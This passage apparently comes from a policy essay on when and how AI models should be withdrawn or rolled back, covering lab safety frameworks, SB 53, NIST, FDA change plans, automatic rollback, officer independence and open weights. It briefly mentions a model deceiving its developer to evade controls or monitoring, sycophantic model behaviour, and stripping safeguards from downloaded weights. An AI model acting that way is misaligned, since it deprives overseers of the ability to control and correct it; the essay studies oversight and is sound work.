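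Concentrating on capability makes sense because, if a model can help someone start an epidemic, it is too dangerous to wait for the first misuse to find out whether the safeguards work. But a test before release can't show everything a model will be able to do later. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on capability, since users may find ways to get more out of the model. A provider may also weaken a safeguard by accident, or give the model a new tool.

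The four frameworks address catastrophic risks, so they don't cover the earlier cases of GPT-4o's sycophantic update, Gemini's historically wrong images, Grok's antisemitic posts and the server faults that degraded Claude. A company could have complied fully with any of the frameworks throughout these episodes without having to withdraw anything. The companies never meant the frameworks to cover ordinary faults, and Anthropic's policy refers readers to its usage policy and other work for those. But the documents that do cover everyday behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, don't contain triggers either.

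There is also dispute over how much the frameworks bind a company, even within their own scope. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, praises its clearer structure but objects that its sections on safeguards generally do not specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. The author concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

### When a competitor lowers its standards

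OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* cites this clause as a sign of competitive pressure. To do so under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

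The last condition is easy to meet if the competitor has almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk is more demanding, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met. The requirement to announce the change is the most useful to outsiders, because they can check whether OpenAI has announced it.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause. The company argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would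 set the pace. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky adds that the company had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if others did not make similar ones.

This argument is stronger for pausing development than for withdrawing a model. A developer that stops training for a year may fall behind permanently, but one that goes back to last month's version for a week, or removes a tool, loses much less. A company could therefore reject a unilateral pause in development and still commit to firm triggers for withdrawing its products.

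Anthropic's policy requires both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the board, to approve the risk report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. Google DeepMind's framework also lets reviewers consider whether another public model is equally capable and less well protected, but it doesn't require extra approval for relying on that comparison.

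### California and NIST

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the law does not specify when a model must be withdrawn. The developer has 15 days to report an incident, except in emergencies.

One kind of reportable incident is a true limit on a model's conduct. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This definition is fairly specific, though people could disagree about what counts as "materially" higher. The developer must report the incident to the state but may keep the model in service.

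SB 53 also makes a large developer's published framework enforceable, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote "we will suspend the model within one hour of a confirmed CJS-4 jailbreak" into that framework, it could be penalised for taking two hours. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording, such as "as appropriate". Companies can also put their more ambitious promises in a document other than the framework the law requires. OpenAI has designated its governance framework, not its preparedness framework, as the one required by the law, and Anthropic deals with SB 53 separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

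A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so a fine of that size alone would not persuade it to accept a long outage. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $300 million.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, is more direct but voluntary. It advises organisations to have mechanisms, with clearly assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that show performance or results inconsistent with their intended use. This advice covers ordinary products as well as the most advanced models. NIST leaves the thresholds to each organisation, so a retailer that adopted the provision would have to decide how many unauthorised refunds were inconsistent with the refund assistant's intended use.

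### Approving changes in advance

The maker of a medical device normally needs new approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change. For AI models that change often, the FDA can approve a set of future changes along with the original device, under a predetermined change control plan. The maker can then introduce those changes without another application.

The plan has three parts. The maker describes the intended changes, sets out how it will develop and test each one (including the results a new version must achieve), and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test properly.

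Suppose a company sells a model that warns hospitals of sepsis. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model every six months on recent patients and release the new version if it detects at least 80% of sepsis cases in a reserved test set and raises no more than ten alerts per 100 patient-days. If a new version detects 85% of cases but raises twelve alerts per 100 patient-days, the company must keep the old one. The company would need a new application to extend the model to children unless the plan included that change.

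This is close to an operating envelope for updates, whose limits an outside authority has agreed to before anyone knows the results. A provider of language models could do the same for routine changes to prompts, filters and reasoning effort. The three changes that degraded Anthropic's coding assistant in spring 2026 were routine changes of this kind, though a plan would have caught them only if its tests had been broad enough. Replacing the whole model would be harder to approve in advance, because a new model may fail in ways that nobody thought to test.

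A plan of this kind applies to changes the maker intends to make. It does not by itself cause an unchanged model to be withdrawn when its patients change, as they did for the Michigan sepsis model during the pandemic. Such a plan might have let the maker supply a retrained version sooner, but the hospital would still have needed its own rule for switching off the old one.

### Automatic rollback and human decisions

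Under Australia's technical standard for government agencies that use AI, agencies should define critical failures in advance and automatically restore the last stable version when one occurs. People should analyse any other failure and decide what to do. The standard also recommends checking that a system works before sending it traffic, and shifting traffic gradually between the old and new versions.

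This division makes sense because severe faults are usually easier to recognise than slight ones. Suppose the retailer's software immediately checks every refund against the order record, and rolls the assistant back after three unauthorised refunds in the same clock hour. At the permitted rate of about one unauthorised refund a day, with refunds spread evenly and errors independent, the rule would trigger a rollback about once in ten years. If a bad update causes 20 an hour, it will usually do so within 15 minutes. A manager who had to be found, briefed and persuaded would probably take longer.

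The same rule is nearly useless against a small increase. If the rate doubles to two a day, the rule will fire less than once a year. A cumulative chart would detect the doubling much sooner, but rolling back helps only if the assistant is the cause, so somebody would first have to work out whether the cause was instead a wave of fraud or a mistake in the order records.

With automation, a fault in the monitoring software could also take a sound model out of service. If the old version sets off the same alarm, the system might switch back and forth between versions. The retailer can prevent this switching by allowing one automatic rollback and requiring a person to approve any further change. For a model that hospitals rely on, it might be safer to let software restrict the model automatically but have people decide whether to suspend it fully.

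The automatic stop that 日本時事新聞 described applies to OpenAI's training work. For models released to the public, the company relies on monitoring and on safeguards that block harmful use, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### Independence from product teams

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's commercial success. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive, but the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. Google DeepMind's framework does not identify its decision-makers, so outsiders can't tell how independent they are.

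The European code partly separates the roles. It requires that the executive in charge of supporting and monitoring risk management not also be responsible for research or product development. The rule does not give that executive the power to withdraw a model.

Anthropic staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one executive who receives the reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. These checks make it harder to hide a bad decision, but they probably do little to help the company act faster when a decision is urgent.

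How many people must agree makes a large difference to an urgent decision. Suppose each of three officers would recognise a real breach 70% of the time and would wrongly order a suspension 2% of the time when shown a sound model. If their judgements are independent, the two simplest rules give very different results:

| Rule | Real breaches acted on | Sound models suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Any one officer can suspend | 97% | 6% |
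| All three must agree | 34% | Under 0.001% |

Colleagues who read the same reports and attend the same meetings don't judge independently, so the real difference would be smaller. Still, the figures support letting one officer order a short suspension and requiring a joint decision to extend it or bring the model back. At least one officer should come from outside the product team and have pay that doesn't depend on the model's sales.

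### Rehearsing a withdrawal

An officer's authority to withdraw a model helps little if the withdrawal doesn't work. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o, and in June 2026 Anthropic found that it could not exclude foreign nationals without excluding everyone. Rehearsals can expose problems like these. The retailer might move a tenth of its traffic to the old version every month, have clerks take over refunds for an hour, and phone the duty manager at an inconvenient time to check that somebody answers.

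Even regular rehearsals give only limited assurance. A rollback procedure that fails one time in ten has a 28% chance of passing twelve monthly rehearsals in a row. Twelve straight successes are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as about 22%. Rehearsals are mainly useful for finding particular faults, such as an expired password or a tool that no longer works with the old version. The published frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not commit the companies to rehearsing the withdrawal of a model from public service.

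### Models that anyone can download

Everything so far assumes that the provider controls the servers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model without permission. The developer can stop distributing the file, change the licence for new users, warn people about the fault and publish a repaired version, but it cannot delete the copies. The European Commission could order a recall, and large hosting companies might comply, but copies on private computers would keep working. Google DeepMind's framework notes that people with access to the weights may also be able to remove the model's safeguards. A developer loses control of the copies in the same way if the weights are stolen, which is one reason the frameworks emphasise security so much.

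Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model for all its users, but an organisation that runs one can still withdraw its own deployment. If the retailer built its refund assistant on a downloaded model, it could use every trigger described above. It would also have the advantage that no outside provider could change or retire the model without the retailer's consent.

The limits that matter most for the developer therefore have to apply before publication, and they have to be stricter than those for a hosted model. Suppose a dangerous fault takes 30 days to discover. A hosted model would do harm for those 30 days, but downloaded copies might remain in use for two years, about 24 times as long. If the harm from the hosted model (M) is five times the loss from holding back a sound model (F), the developer should hold the model back when the probability of the fault exceeds 17%. If the harm is 24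 times greater and the loss is the same, the threshold falls to about 0.8%.

Google DeepMind's framework allows weaker security for a model if the company judges that the benefits of publishing its weights outweigh the risks. The benefits can be large, since researchers can study the model and small companies can adapt it. But the framework sets no measurable test for making that judgement, and the company cannot take the weights back once it has published them.

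A developer can learn more about a model before publishing its weights by first offering it through its own servers. It might decide in advance to publish the weights only after six months of hosted service with no serious breach. That record would show only how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, so the developer would also need to test versions that skilled people had retrained to remove those safeguards.
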